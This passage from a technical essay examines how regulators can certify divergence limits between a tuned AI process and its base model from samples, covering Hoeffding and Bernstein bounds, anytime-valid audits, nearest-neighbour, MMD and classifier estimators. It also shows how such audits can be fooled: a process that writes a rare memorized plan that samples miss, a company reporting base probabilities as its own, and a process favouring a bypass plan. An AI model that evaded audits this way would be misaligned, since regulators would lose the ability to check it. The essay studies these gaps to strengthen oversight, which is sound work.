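1. P′ gives every output at least 1/N of the probability that Q gives it. No density ratio exceeds N, so KL(Q‖P′) is at most ln N.
2. On samples from P′, a valid method must therefore report at most ln N, except with probability δ.
3. All N samples from P′ come from its P part with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4. In that case they are indistinguishable from samples of P.
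4. If the method reported more than ln N on samples from P with a probability above 4δ, it would do so on samples from P′ with a probability above δ, which step 2 forbids.

With N samples, we can't rule out that the base behaves like Q once in N times, and if it does, the KL is at most ln N. A million samples therefore can't establish a KL above 13.8 nats. Establishing 20 nats takes 485 million samples, the same number as in the table.

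*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the limit for the case where Q is also known only through samples. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends it to measures of dependence built from other divergences, including chi-square. It also covers neural networks trained to estimate KL, and a later section describes how these fail at large divergence. An earlier paper claimed that one such estimator needs only a polynomial number of samples, but McAllester and Stratos found that its proof misapplied a standard inequality.

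### When the cost is not exponential

The limit applies only when the examiner doesn't know P's probabilities. An examiner who can evaluate P(y) can tell the altered base P′ from P, because P′ gives Q's typical outputs noticeably higher probabilities. With samples from Q and both densities, the examiner can estimate the KL by averaging the log ratios, which is the k1 estimate of the previous section. The number of samples needed depends on how much the log ratios vary. For normal distributions of equal width, the log ratios have a standard deviation of √(2·KL), so a typical error of 10% takes about 67 samples at 3 nats, 20 at 10 nats and 10 at 20 nats. At 20 nats, importance sampling from P would need hundreds of millions.

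Because the average is taken over the logarithm of the density ratio, an output that Q produces once in 1,000 times, with a ratio of e^20, adds only 0.02 nats. Missing it in a sample from Q therefore barely changes the estimate. The same output would appear about once in 485 billion draws from P.

The pumping station's operator is in between, with samples of the winning plans and their probabilities under P, but not under Q. The KL is the average of −ln P(y) over those plans minus the entropy of Q, which is the average of −ln Q(y). The first average is easy to estimate. McAllester and Stratos proved another logarithmic limit for estimating the entropy with methods that look only at how often outputs repeat in the sample. If 1,000 plans are all different, they could come from a few hundred million possible plans or from vastly more. With 98% probability, a 99%-confidence lower limit on the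 entropy will be no higher than 19.1 nats. If the plans are 2,000 tokens long and really have about 1 nat of entropy per token, subtracting 19.1 from the first average leaves an upper limit on the KL of nearly 2,000 nats, even if the true KL is only 3. To get a tighter limit, the operator has to use knowledge of how the program picks its winner.

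## When can samples certify an upper limit on the divergence?

Averaging the log density ratio over samples from Q can give a good estimate of KL(Q‖P), but a regulator needs an upper limit that holds with, say, 99% confidence. No method that works for every P and Q can give a finite upper limit from N independent samples from Q, even if the regulator can compute Q(y) and P(y) for each sample y.

The reason is that the log density ratio has lopsided tails. Large negative values are always rare under Q. If an output's log ratio is −t or lower, then Q(y) is at most e^(−t)P(y). Adding up all such outputs gives

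Pr[ln Q(y)/P(y) ≤ −t] ≤ e^(−t)

where y comes from Q. A log ratio of −10 or lower therefore turns up at most once in 22,000 outputs, and all the negative log ratios together lower the KL by at most 1/e, or 0.37 nats. Large positive values have no such limit. A process can write, once in 10,000 times, a text that the base would essentially never write.

### A process that defeats any limit

Suppose a process copies the base except on two plans. The first is a memorized plan of 2,000 tokens, which the process writes once in 10,000 times. The base gives each of those tokens a probability of e^(−10), so it gives the whole plan a probability of e^(−20,000). To make room for the memorized plan, the process never writes the second plan, which the base writes once in 10,000 times. Every other plan has a log ratio of exactly 0. The KL is (20,000 − ln 10,000)/10,000, or 2.0 nats, and all of it comes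 from the memorized plan.

A sample of 10,000 plans has a 37% chance of missing that plan. The regulator then sees 10,000 zeros, which is also what a process identical to the base would produce. If the regulator's method turns 10,000 zeros into an upper limit of 1 nat, it will be wrong about this process 37% of the time, although its stated error rate is at most 1%. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because the memorized plan could be longer. In general, an event that Q produces once in N times, and that P produces with probability e^(−L), adds roughly L/N to the KL, and L can be arbitrarily large.

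The same difficulty arises when the examiner doesn't know the densities. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) proved in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that every KL estimator has an infinite worst-case squared error, however many samples it uses, even with only two possible outputs. In their example, Q picks each output half the time, and the first output has a probability of 1/(2s) under one base and e^(−s) under another. If s is one million, 10,000 samples from either base will almost certainly not contain the first output, yet the KL is 6.6 nats for the first base and about 500,000 nats for the second.

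Max-divergence is no easier to certify. Pure differential privacy requires the max-divergence between an algorithm's outputs on two databases that differ in one record to be at most ε. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that an outsider cannot verify this with any finite number of runs, even if the test may be wrong a third of the time. Their proof uses an output that has probability e^(−A−ε) on one database. On the other, its probability is e^(−A) if the algorithm is private and e^(−2A) if it is not. Telling these cases apart takes on the order of e^A/A runs, and A can be arbitrarily large.

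Lower limits are easier to obtain. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Alabi, 2026) gives one for Rényi divergence that assumes nothing about the tails, using samples from the base and their exact density ratios. Because an average of non-negative numbers is rarely far above its true mean, subtracting ln(100)/(α − 1) from the estimate at order α gives a lower limit with 99% confidence. At order 2, this means subtracting 4.6 nats. A regulator can therefore sometimes use samples to prove that a company has exceeded a promised limit on divergence, but never to prove that it has complied. Some violations will still go undetected because they involve outputs too rare to sample. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that even a procedure meant only to disprove pure differential privacy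 is impossible in general.

### What needs no assumption about the tail

The regulator can certify a useful limit on the log ratios of most outputs instead of on the average. If b is the largest of the N log ratios, then with 99% confidence at most 4.6/N of the process's outputs have a larger one. (If the share were higher, the chance that N samples included none of those outputs would be below 1%.) So, with the same confidence, the probability of any event under Q is at most e^b times its probability under P, plus 4.6/N.

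Suppose the base writes a harmful plan once in a million outputs, and the largest log ratio in 10,000 samples is 5. The process then writes harmful plans at most 0.06% of the time, whereas a KL limit of 1 nat allows up to 9.5%. But most of the 0.06% comes from the 4.6/N term, and reducing that term to one in a million takes 4.6 million samples.

Differential privacy also becomes verifiable if it allows a small probability δ of exceeding the limit, although an outsider who sees only outputs needs more runs to verify it. Gilbert and McMillan found that the number of runs grows as 1/δ², so a δ around 10^(−8), which they describe as typical, requires on the order of 10^16 runs.

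### If the log ratio has a known maximum

To certify an upper limit on the KL itself, the regulator needs a guarantee about the outputs the sample missed. The simplest guarantee is that the log ratio never exceeds some number B. As the memorized plan showed, the largest log ratio in the sample cannot serve as B. B has to come from how the process is built, for example from mixing a uniform floor into the base, which a later section describes.

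No assumption about negative log ratios is necessary. The regulator can replace each one with zero, which raises the average by at most 0.37 nats and keeps the upper limit valid. All the values then lie between 0 and B. By Hoeffding's inequality, their true mean exceeds their sample average by at most

B √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with confidence 1 − δ. With 10,000 samples, 99% confidence and a maximum of 50 nats, the margin is 0.76 nats. For a text of 1,000 tokens, where each token's log ratio can be as high as 10 nats, B is 10,000 and the margin is 152 nats. That tells the regulator nothing about a process that is supposed to stay within 2 nats. Getting back to 0.76 nats would take 400 million samples.

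Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of values between 0 and B. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the spread in the sample instead. One common version has the margin

s √(2 ln(2/δ) / N) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

where s is the sample standard deviation. The maximum B still matters, but its effect now shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. The table gives the margins for 10,000 samples at 99% confidence, with s at 3 nats for the Bernstein bound.

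| Largest possible log ratio | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Least possible when every sampled log ratio is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nats | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 nats | 152 | 12.5 | 4.6 |

The last column comes from the memorized-plan argument. A plan that the process produces with probability 0.00046 has a 1% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000. If its log ratio is B, it contributes 0.00046 × B to the KL, and any valid method has to allow for it. Long texts therefore need large samples whichever method is used, but the sample sizes can still be practical. For the 1,000-token text, about 125,000 samples bring the second term of the Bernstein bound down to 1 nat.

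The same assumption is much less useful for Rényi divergence, because the estimate averages a power of the ratio instead of its logarithm. Kim and colleagues give an upper limit, also based on Hoeffding's inequality, in which the margin inside the logarithm grows as e^(αB). For the bypass-favouring process of the first section, B is 3.91 nats and the order-2 divergence is 3.23. With 10,000 base samples the limit is about 4.2 nats, which is worse than the 3.91 that the assumption already guarantees. With a million samples it falls to about 3.4. If B were 50 nats, no feasible number of samples would improve on the assumption.

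Kim and colleagues also prove two-sided intervals for divergences that a neural network estimates from samples, but these intervals cover the highest value that networks of the chosen kind can reach. The true divergence may be higher than that value, so the upper end of the interval is not an upper limit on the true divergence. *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression* (2025) bounds the error relative to the true KL and Rényi divergences, but only within restricted classes of distributions.

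### If the variance has a known limit

Some processes have no useful maximum, but their designers may be able to show that the standard deviation of the log ratio is at most σ. The ordinary average is then a poor basis for a certificate, because one extreme sample can distort it. The median-of-means method is more robust:

1. Divide the samples into groups. For 99% confidence, 37 groups are enough, which means about 270 samples per group when N is 10,000.
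2. Average the log ratios in each group. By Chebyshev's inequality, each average has at least a 75% chance of being within 2σ/√270 of the KL.
3. Take the median of the group averages. It can be further off only if at least half the groups are, which happens less than 1% of the time.

The margin is 0.12σ, or 1.2 nats if σ is 10 nats. The length of the text affects the margin only through σ. But σ cannot be determined from the sample. In the memorized-plan example, the true standard deviation is 200 nats, while a sample that misses the plan has a standard deviation of zero. With σ at 200, the margin is 24 nats, which covers the true KL of 2 nats but is too wide to be of much use.

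### If the outputs fall into a known, finite set

Suppose an inspector sorts plans into 1,000 kinds and knows how often the base produces each kind, which is at least once in a million for all of them. The inspector can then certify a limit without knowing Q's density. The first step is to draw a sample from Q and build an estimated distribution Q̂ from the counts. The KL splits exactly into two parts:

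KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q̂) + E[ln Q̂(y)/P(y)]

where E is the average over outputs from Q. The second part is the mean of a known function with a known range, here at most 28 nats, so a second sample and Hoeffding's inequality can limit it. The first part is the error of the estimate Q̂. If Q̂ simply uses the observed frequencies, this error is infinite whenever the sample has missed a kind of plan that Q can produce. The Laplace estimator avoids this by adding one to every count.

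Canonne, Sun and Suresh (2023), in *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence*, proved an upper limit on the Laplace estimator's error with explicit constants. For 1,000 kinds of output, a million samples and 99.5% confidence, the limit is 0.13 nats. Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, analysed an estimator that adds only to the counts of rarely seen kinds, and their formula gives 0.07 nats. Using a second million samples adds a Hoeffding margin of about 0.05 nats. With 10,000 samples, the two limits on estimator error are 13 and 7.5 nats at the same confidence, even though the Laplace estimator's average error is at most 0.1 nats.

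If the inspector also has to learn P from samples, the density ratio must have a known maximum too. Bu and colleagues and *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) independently found that, with K possible outputs and a ratio of at most R, a good estimate takes on the order of K/ln K samples from Q and KR/ln K from P. Neither approach is feasible for whole texts, because there are astronomically many possible texts. A certificate for 1,000 kinds of plan covers only the distribution over those kinds, and by the data processing inequality the distribution over full texts may have moved much further.

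### If the reported densities are wrong

When the company supplies the values of Q(y), errors in those values can make the estimated KL too low. Let Q̂ now stand for the density that the company reports. By the formula that splits the KL in two, the average of ln Q̂(y)/P(y) over real outputs is lower than the true KL by KL(Q‖Q̂). If a company reported the base's probabilities as its own, the log ratio would be zero for every output, however far its process had moved. A company could also misreport Q by accident, for instance by computing probabilities from an old version of its model.

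In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) study this kind of average, where the outputs may come from a third distribution. They prove that even if the examiner knows Q̂ and P exactly, a 99% confidence interval valid for every such distribution must be at least [KL(Q̂‖P) + KL(P‖Q̂)]/N wide with probability 92% or more. The argument resembles the memorized-plan example, since one output in N could come from Q̂ or from P without the sample showing it. As they acknowledge, the bound is weak. If the two KLs add up to 100 nats, it would allow an interval only 0.01 nats wide from 10,000 samples.

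Another theorem in the paper gives a much larger minimum interval width, KL(Q‖Q̂) + KL(Q‖P) − 2 ln N, but it cannot be right as stated. Suppose there are two outputs, with log ratios of 50 and −50, and the process nearly always produces the first. The theorem implies that a valid interval from 10,000 samples must be at least 31 nats wide, but Hoeffding's inequality gives one 3.3 nats wide.

### Warning signs in the tail

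When no maximum or variance limit is available, the sample may at least show that something is wrong. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest importance weights. With 10,000 samples the fit uses the top 300. Its shape parameter k describes how heavy the tail is:

| Shape k | What it means for the weights |
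|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The variance is finite |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but smoothed estimates are still usable |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence is too slow to be practical, and error estimates are unreliable |
| 1 or more | Even the mean does not exist |

Vehtari and colleagues recommend that software warn the user when the estimated k exceeds 0.7. They also replace the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, which steadies the estimate but introduces some bias. They advise running the check on the quantity being averaged as well as on the weights. For a KL estimate from base samples, that quantity is w ln w, so its tail is the relevant one. An examiner with samples from Q can fit the same curve to the largest log ratios.

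A high k is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a low k doesn't guarantee that the estimate is reliable, because the fit extrapolates from the sampled outputs. In the batch of 100 base plans without a bypass, the 20 largest weights are all 0.6, so there is no tail to fit. There is also no tail to fit in 10,000 zeros from the process with the memorized plan.

### Audits that continue

A regulator may want to keep checking a service after approving it, but an ordinary 99% limit is valid only for one sample size chosen in advance. If the regulator computes a new limit each week from fresh samples, the chance that at least one of a year's 52 limits is wrong can reach 41%. Pooling the weekly samples doesn't remove the problem, particularly if the company can ask for the audit to stop in the first week when the limit looks good.

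Anytime-valid methods give limits that hold at all sample sizes at once. One such method uses a betting game. It requires the log ratio to have a known maximum B, and it sets negative values to zero. To test whether the mean of the resulting values could be m or more, the regulator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each output, the regulator multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(m − x), where x is the output's value and λ is a bet between 0 and 1/(B − m), chosen before seeing x. If the mean is m or more, the stake cannot grow on average, whatever the bets. By Ville's inequality, which *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (Manole and Ramdas, 2021) also uses, the stake then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If it reaches 100, the regulator can rule out a mean of m or more.

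With B at 10,000 and a run of 10,000 zeros, the highest allowed bets rule out every mean above 4.6 nats, the lowest possible limit in the earlier table. But a single output at the maximum would lose the whole stake. A safer approach is to calculate how fast the stake would have grown under the best fixed bet in hindsight, and to set a higher threshold to compensate. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) uses this growth rate. *Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean* (2025) gives a threshold that is valid at every sample size, which leads to a limit of 15.5 nats for the same run of zeros.

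Manole and Ramdas extend the idea to divergences that the examiner estimates from counts, including KL over a finite set of outputs. Their limits are wider than single-use limits by a factor that depends only on the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size, which barely grows in practice. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that the approach works for many other divergences, including total variation. But plugging in the observed frequencies fails for KL between continuous distributions, because two samples almost never contain the same value. Manole and Ramdas also assume that every sample comes from the same two distributions, so a company that updates its model has to start a new audit.

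## What can be learned from samples alone?

The methods so far require computing at least one density or counting how often each output on a short list occurs. Neither is possible for a sealed search program that writes long texts. The examiner can collect outputs from the program (samples from Q) and from the base (samples from P), and has to infer the density ratio by comparing the two collections.

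### Distances to the nearest outputs

Samples lie close together where the density is high. Suppose each output is a point in a space of d dimensions. If a ball around one of N samples contains k of the others, its probability is about k/(N − 1), and dividing by its volume gives a rough density. Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009), in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*, use this idea to estimate the ratio of two densities. For each output from Q, let ε be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other outputs from Q, and ν the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the base outputs. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, and k cancels, so with N outputs from Q and M from P the estimate is:

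KL(Q‖P) ≈ (d/N) Σ ln(ν/ε) + ln[M/(N − 1)]

Suppose an output from Q lies, in two dimensions, 0.1 from the nearest other output from Q and 0.3 from the nearest base output. The circle around it that reaches the base output has nine times the area of the circle that reaches the other output from Q. With large samples of equal size, this output therefore adds ln 9, or 2.2 nats, to the sum. Wang and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true KL as both samples grow.

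Convergence can be very slow when the distributions are far apart. For example, two one-dimensional normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres 10 apart have a KL of 50 nats, but with 10,000 samples from each and k = 1, the formula gives about 11. The furthest base sample is only about 3.9 from the base's centre, so a typical output from Q is about 6 from the nearest one. The formula treats the base density there as proportional to 1/ν, but the true density falls exponentially with the square of the distance from the centre. *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* (2016) notes that a related method similarly underestimates the mutual information of strongly dependent variables.

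Even for distributions that are close together, the bias shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions. The formula assumes that the density is roughly constant within each ball, but in high dimensions the balls are large because a point's nearest neighbours are nearly as far away as the other points. If 10,000 points evenly fill a unit cube, a smaller cube that contains one point on average has sides of length 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.40 in ten and 0.91 in a hundred.

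*Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) proves that for smooth distributions with thin tails, the bias shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the smaller sample size and d is the dimension. Halving the bias takes about 4 times as many samples in two dimensions, 64 times in ten and 2,000 times in twenty. The bias is worse for distributions with sharp edges, because balls near an edge extend into empty space. The paper also proves that no other method has a much better rate across the same classes of distributions. Without some restriction on the distributions, no sample size is enough for every continuous pair, because a density can have steps too fine for a sample of any given size to reveal.

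To apply the method to text, an examiner first needs to turn each text into a point. The usual way is an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By the data processing inequality, the KL between embeddings is at most the KL between texts. But the estimate itself can be far too high or too low:

- With 768 dimensions, a 1% error in the typical distance ratio changes the estimate by 7.6 nats.
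- Embeddings may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. If that surface has 20 dimensions, the correct multiplier is 20, and using 768 inflates the sum 38-fold.
- If the program returns the same text twice, ε is zero for k = 1 and the formula gives infinity.

*Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) suggests first using known structure to reduce the number of dimensions. It reports that the method was most reliable in four dimensions when k was the square root of the sample size. An examiner could similarly compress each embedding to a few numbers, but the result would cover only differences that remain after compression.

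### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities instead of densities. It uses a kernel k(x, y), which is a function that scores how similar two outputs are, here from 0 for unrelated outputs to 1 for identical ones. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h determines how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. With x and x′ drawn from Q, and y and y′ from P:

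MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

If Q and P are identical, outputs from Q resemble base outputs as much as they resemble each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if Q and P are identical. The name comes from an equivalent definition of MMD as the largest difference between a function's averages under Q and under P, over all functions in a class that the kernel defines.

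The three-plan example from the first section shows how differently MMD and KL behave. If the kernel is 1 for identical plans and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of (Q(y) − P(y))² over all plans y.

| | MMD² | KL(Q‖P), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Process that favours the bypass | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| Process that nearly always repairs | 0.46 | 0.62 |

MMD ranks the two processes in the opposite order from KL because it depends on differences in probability, not ratios. A rise from 1% to 50% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 99%.

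MMD still gives a lower bound on KL. For kernels with values between 0 and 1 that give identical outputs a score of 1, MMD is at most √2 times the total variation. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality gives KL ≥ MMD². But MMD² never exceeds 2, so the bound is at most 2 nats, even if the true KL is 200.

Conversely, a small MMD does not bound KL. For the previous section's process with the memorized plan, the MMD is at most 0.00014 no matter how long the plan is or how large the KL becomes.

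Tests based on MMD do not work well in high dimensions. People have sometimes concluded otherwise because the typical error of the MMD estimate shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, whatever the dimension. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) shows that the tests' power, their chance of detecting a real difference, falls polynomially as the dimension grows. For a fair comparison across dimensions, the paper holds the size of the difference fixed, for example by fixing the KL.

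The reason is that the MMD itself shrinks. Take two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction and centres 2 apart, so that the KL is 2 nats in any number of dimensions. If h is the typical distance between two base samples, a common choice, the values are:

| Dimensions | KL, nats | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.0012 |

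When the distributions are identical, the random error of the MMD² estimate also shrinks with the dimension, but more slowly. In this example, the number of samples needed to detect the difference grows roughly as the square root of the dimension. Differences that leave the average output unchanged are harder to detect, because a kernel with a large bandwidth mostly compares averages. MMD is therefore better suited to testing whether two distributions differ than to measuring how far apart they are. Auditors use it for such tests on model APIs, as a later section describes.

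### Training a classifier to tell the outputs apart

A classifier can estimate the density ratio itself. Give it equal numbers of outputs from Q and P, and train it to predict the probability c(y) that output y came from Q. By Bayes' rule, the ideal answer is

c(y) = Q(y) / [Q(y) + P(y)]

The odds c(y)/(1 − c(y)) are then Q(y)/P(y), so the classifier's log-odds are the log density ratio. Their average over new outputs from Q estimates KL(Q‖P). If the training data contain ten base outputs for every output from Q, the examiner adds ln 10 to the log-odds. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct source, and its average is lowest when c(y) has its ideal value.

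For a one-dimensional example, let P be a normal distribution centred at 0 and Q one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The log density ratio is

ln Q(y)/P(y) = y²/2 − (y − 2)²/2 = 2y − 2

The ideal classifier gives a 50% probability that an output came from Q at y = 1, 88% at y = 2 and 98% at y = 3. Its log-odds are 2y − 2. Outputs from Q average 2, so their log-odds average 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 nats, which is the KL. The log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, so 1,000 new outputs from Q estimate this average with a standard error of about 0.06 nats. The examiner also has to learn the slope and intercept from data, which is easy here because the two distributions overlap.

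This method needs no embedding, because the classifier can be a language model that reads whole texts. It does need the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, which they may not be even if the classifier tells the sources apart well. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that a classifier's score can be trusted as a ratio only after separate calibration checks. One simple check is whether the classifier's odds average 1 over base outputs, as importance weights should.

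### The density chasm

Moving Q's centre from 2 to 10 raises the KL to 50 nats and changes the log density ratio to 10y − 50. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, typically no samples fall between about 3.9 and 6.1. A classifier with log-odds of 5y − 25 also separates the samples almost perfectly. Its average loss differs from the correct classifier's by about one millionth of a nat, which is far too little to detect with 10,000 samples, yet its KL estimate is 25 nats. A classifier with log-odds of 20y − 100 separates the samples at least as well and gives an estimate of 100 nats. The calibration check doesn't help, because even the correct classifier's odds average nearly zero over 10,000 base samples.

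Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, classifiers typically worked well up to a KL of about 20 nats and were often badly wrong beyond that. To isolate the cause, they compared two normal distributions with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had the correct form and one unknown parameter, which they found by grid search, so neither a poor model nor poor training could explain an error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far off. The KL in that example is only 13.3 nats, so 20 nats is not a safe threshold for every problem.

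Their remedy is telescoping, which splits one hard comparison into several easy ones:

Q(y)/P(y) = [Q(y)/p₁(y)] × [p₁(y)/p₂(y)] × … × [pₘ(y)/P(y)]

The intermediate distributions p₁ to pₘ lead gradually from Q to P, and a separate classifier output estimates each ratio. Rhodes and colleagues don't need a formula for the intermediate distributions, because they make samples from them by taking a weighted combination of an output from Q and one from P. In the example with centres 10 apart, nine intermediate distributions can have centres at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Neighbouring distributions then have a KL of only 0.5 nats, so they overlap enough for each classifier to learn from.

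When the widths of the two distributions differed by a factor of a million, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which measures how much two variables depend on each other as the KL between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For normal variables with 320 dimensions, telescoping was accurate at about 80 nats, while a single classifier failed above 20.

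Weighted combinations don't work for text, since half of one word plus half of another is meaningless. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues instead take some components from one sample and the rest from another. They used this method to measure about 35 nats of mutual information between grids of handwritten characters. Applied to maintenance plans, it would produce a text that starts as one plan and ends as another, and a classifier might easily distinguish that text from both. Models saved partway through tuning might be better intermediates, but an outside examiner rarely has access to them.

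### What telescoping leaves to extrapolation

Each classifier in the chain is trained on samples from two neighbouring distributions, but the KL estimate evaluates all of them on outputs from Q. In the example, the classifier that compares the distributions centred at 0 and 1 has hardly any training samples above 5, yet it must estimate the log ratio for outputs near 10, where the correct value is about 9.5. A small error in its slope becomes a large error there. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can ruin the combined estimate even when every classifier is accurate on its own training distributions.

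They proposed a multinomial version, in which one classifier sorts samples from Q, P and the intermediate distributions into their sources. It gives every source a score, and the difference between the scores for Q and P is the log density ratio. In their one-dimensional tests, one broad extra distribution that overlaps both Q and P was enough. The results, in nats, were:

| Test with normal distributions | True value | One classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
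|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, different centres | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions, same centre | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different centres | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The single classifier gives 20 to 29 nats whatever the true value is, so when it gives 22 nats, the true value could be about 22 or far more.

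The multinomial estimates can exceed ln N, the limit given in an earlier section for any distribution-free lower bound from N base samples, because the method is not distribution-free. In the one-dimensional tests, Srivastava and colleagues got the same results with 1,000 samples as with 100,000, although ln 1,000 is only 6.9. The scores in these tests were quadratic functions, and the log density ratio of two normal distributions is exactly quadratic. The samples show that the base is rare near Q, and the quadratic form determines how rare. Telescoping also used quadratic functions when it reached 80 nats.

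The assumption does not have to hold exactly. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced one or both normal distributions with heavier-tailed ones, the estimates stayed within about 10% of the true value. But nobody knows a simple formula for the log density ratio of two distributions over maintenance plans. If the base produces Q's typical plans, say, once in a million samples, a smooth extrapolation from a few thousand samples will miss this and overestimate the KL.

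### Following a continuous path

Much recent work makes the intermediate steps infinitely small. If p_t is a distribution that changes smoothly from P at t = 0 to Q at t = 1, then

ln Q(y)/P(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂/∂t) ln p_t(y) dt

A neural network learns the rate of change inside the integral from samples along the path. In the example with centres 10 apart, p_t is centred at 10t and the rate of change is 10(y − 10t). Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 10y − 50, the correct log density ratio.

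Any smooth path gives the same answer in theory, but in practice the network makes larger errors on some paths than on others. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a term that the usual training objective leaves out, the variance of the rate of change along the path. Their method learns a path that keeps this variance low. When the true value was 40 nats in 160 dimensions, five standard paths gave average estimates between 31.5 and 41.7. The learned path gave 40.6 under one constraint on its shape and 37.2 under another.

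Computing the integral usually means running the network dozens of times for each output. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, avoid this by writing the rate of change as a weighted sum of fixed functions of t whose integrals are known. One run of the network gives the weights. The accuracy depends heavily on which family of functions the user picks. These are typical errors in nats, computed from the mean squared errors in the paper:

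| True value, nats | Gaussian | Inverse multiquadric | Matérn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | below 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 21.4 |

The best family at 30 nats is not the best at 40, so an examiner who doesn't know the true value can't tell which to choose. However, the one-step method is fast enough for monitoring. In tests where Q drifted away from a fixed base, its KL estimates followed the true value closely, while older methods lagged behind large changes even with 50 network runs per output.

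One can also train a generative model on both sets of samples and compare the densities it implies. In *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026) train one model that turns random noise into data from either distribution, depending on a label. To compare the densities of a given output, they trace it back towards noise and add up the changes in the log ratio along the way. With 100,000 samples from each distribution and 320 dimensions, their best variant had an average error in mutual information of 1.2 nats, compared with 2.2 for the best competing method and 26.7 for a plain classifier.

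These methods can measure divergences of tens of nats on standard test problems. Most of those problems involve normal distributions or other smooth families of continuous variables, where the true divergence is known. Long texts are discrete, and the true divergence between distributions over them is not known, so good results on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how accurate the methods would be on a language model's plans.

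### Lower limits, but no upper limit

For any function T(y), including a trained classifier's log-odds,

KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[T(y)] − ln E_P[e^T(y)]

where the subscripts show which distribution each average is over. To see why, multiply P by e^T and rescale the result to sum to 1, which gives a new distribution P_T. The right-hand side is then exactly KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖P_T), and a KL divergence is never negative. The bound is tight when T is the true log density ratio, and a worse classifier gives a lower value.

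This guarantee holds for exact averages, but sample averages can break it because the second average depends on rare base outputs with very large values of e^T. When the centres are 10 apart, the formula typically gives around 70 nats instead of 50 with 10,000 samples, even if the log ratio is correct. The plain average of a classifier's log-odds has no guarantee, as the classifier that gave 100 nats shows.

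An examiner can get a reliable lower bound on the KL from the classifier's yes-or-no decisions alone. In the same example, suppose a classifier trained on one set of samples makes no mistakes on 10,000 new samples from each distribution. Then, with 98% confidence, it classifies at least 99.954% of all outputs from Q as coming from Q, and at most 0.046% of base outputs. By the data processing inequality, the full KL is at least the KL between these two yes-or-no distributions, which is 7.7 nats. This is far below the true 50, but no distribution-free method could do much better, because such bounds can't be much larger than the log of the sample size, and ln 10,000 is 9.2.

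An upper bound would require showing that no better classifier exists. The identity above gives the shortfall as KL(Q‖P_T), another unknown divergence, and estimating it from samples raises the same problem. More training may raise the lower bound, but the bound may stop rising only because this kind of classifier has reached its limit.

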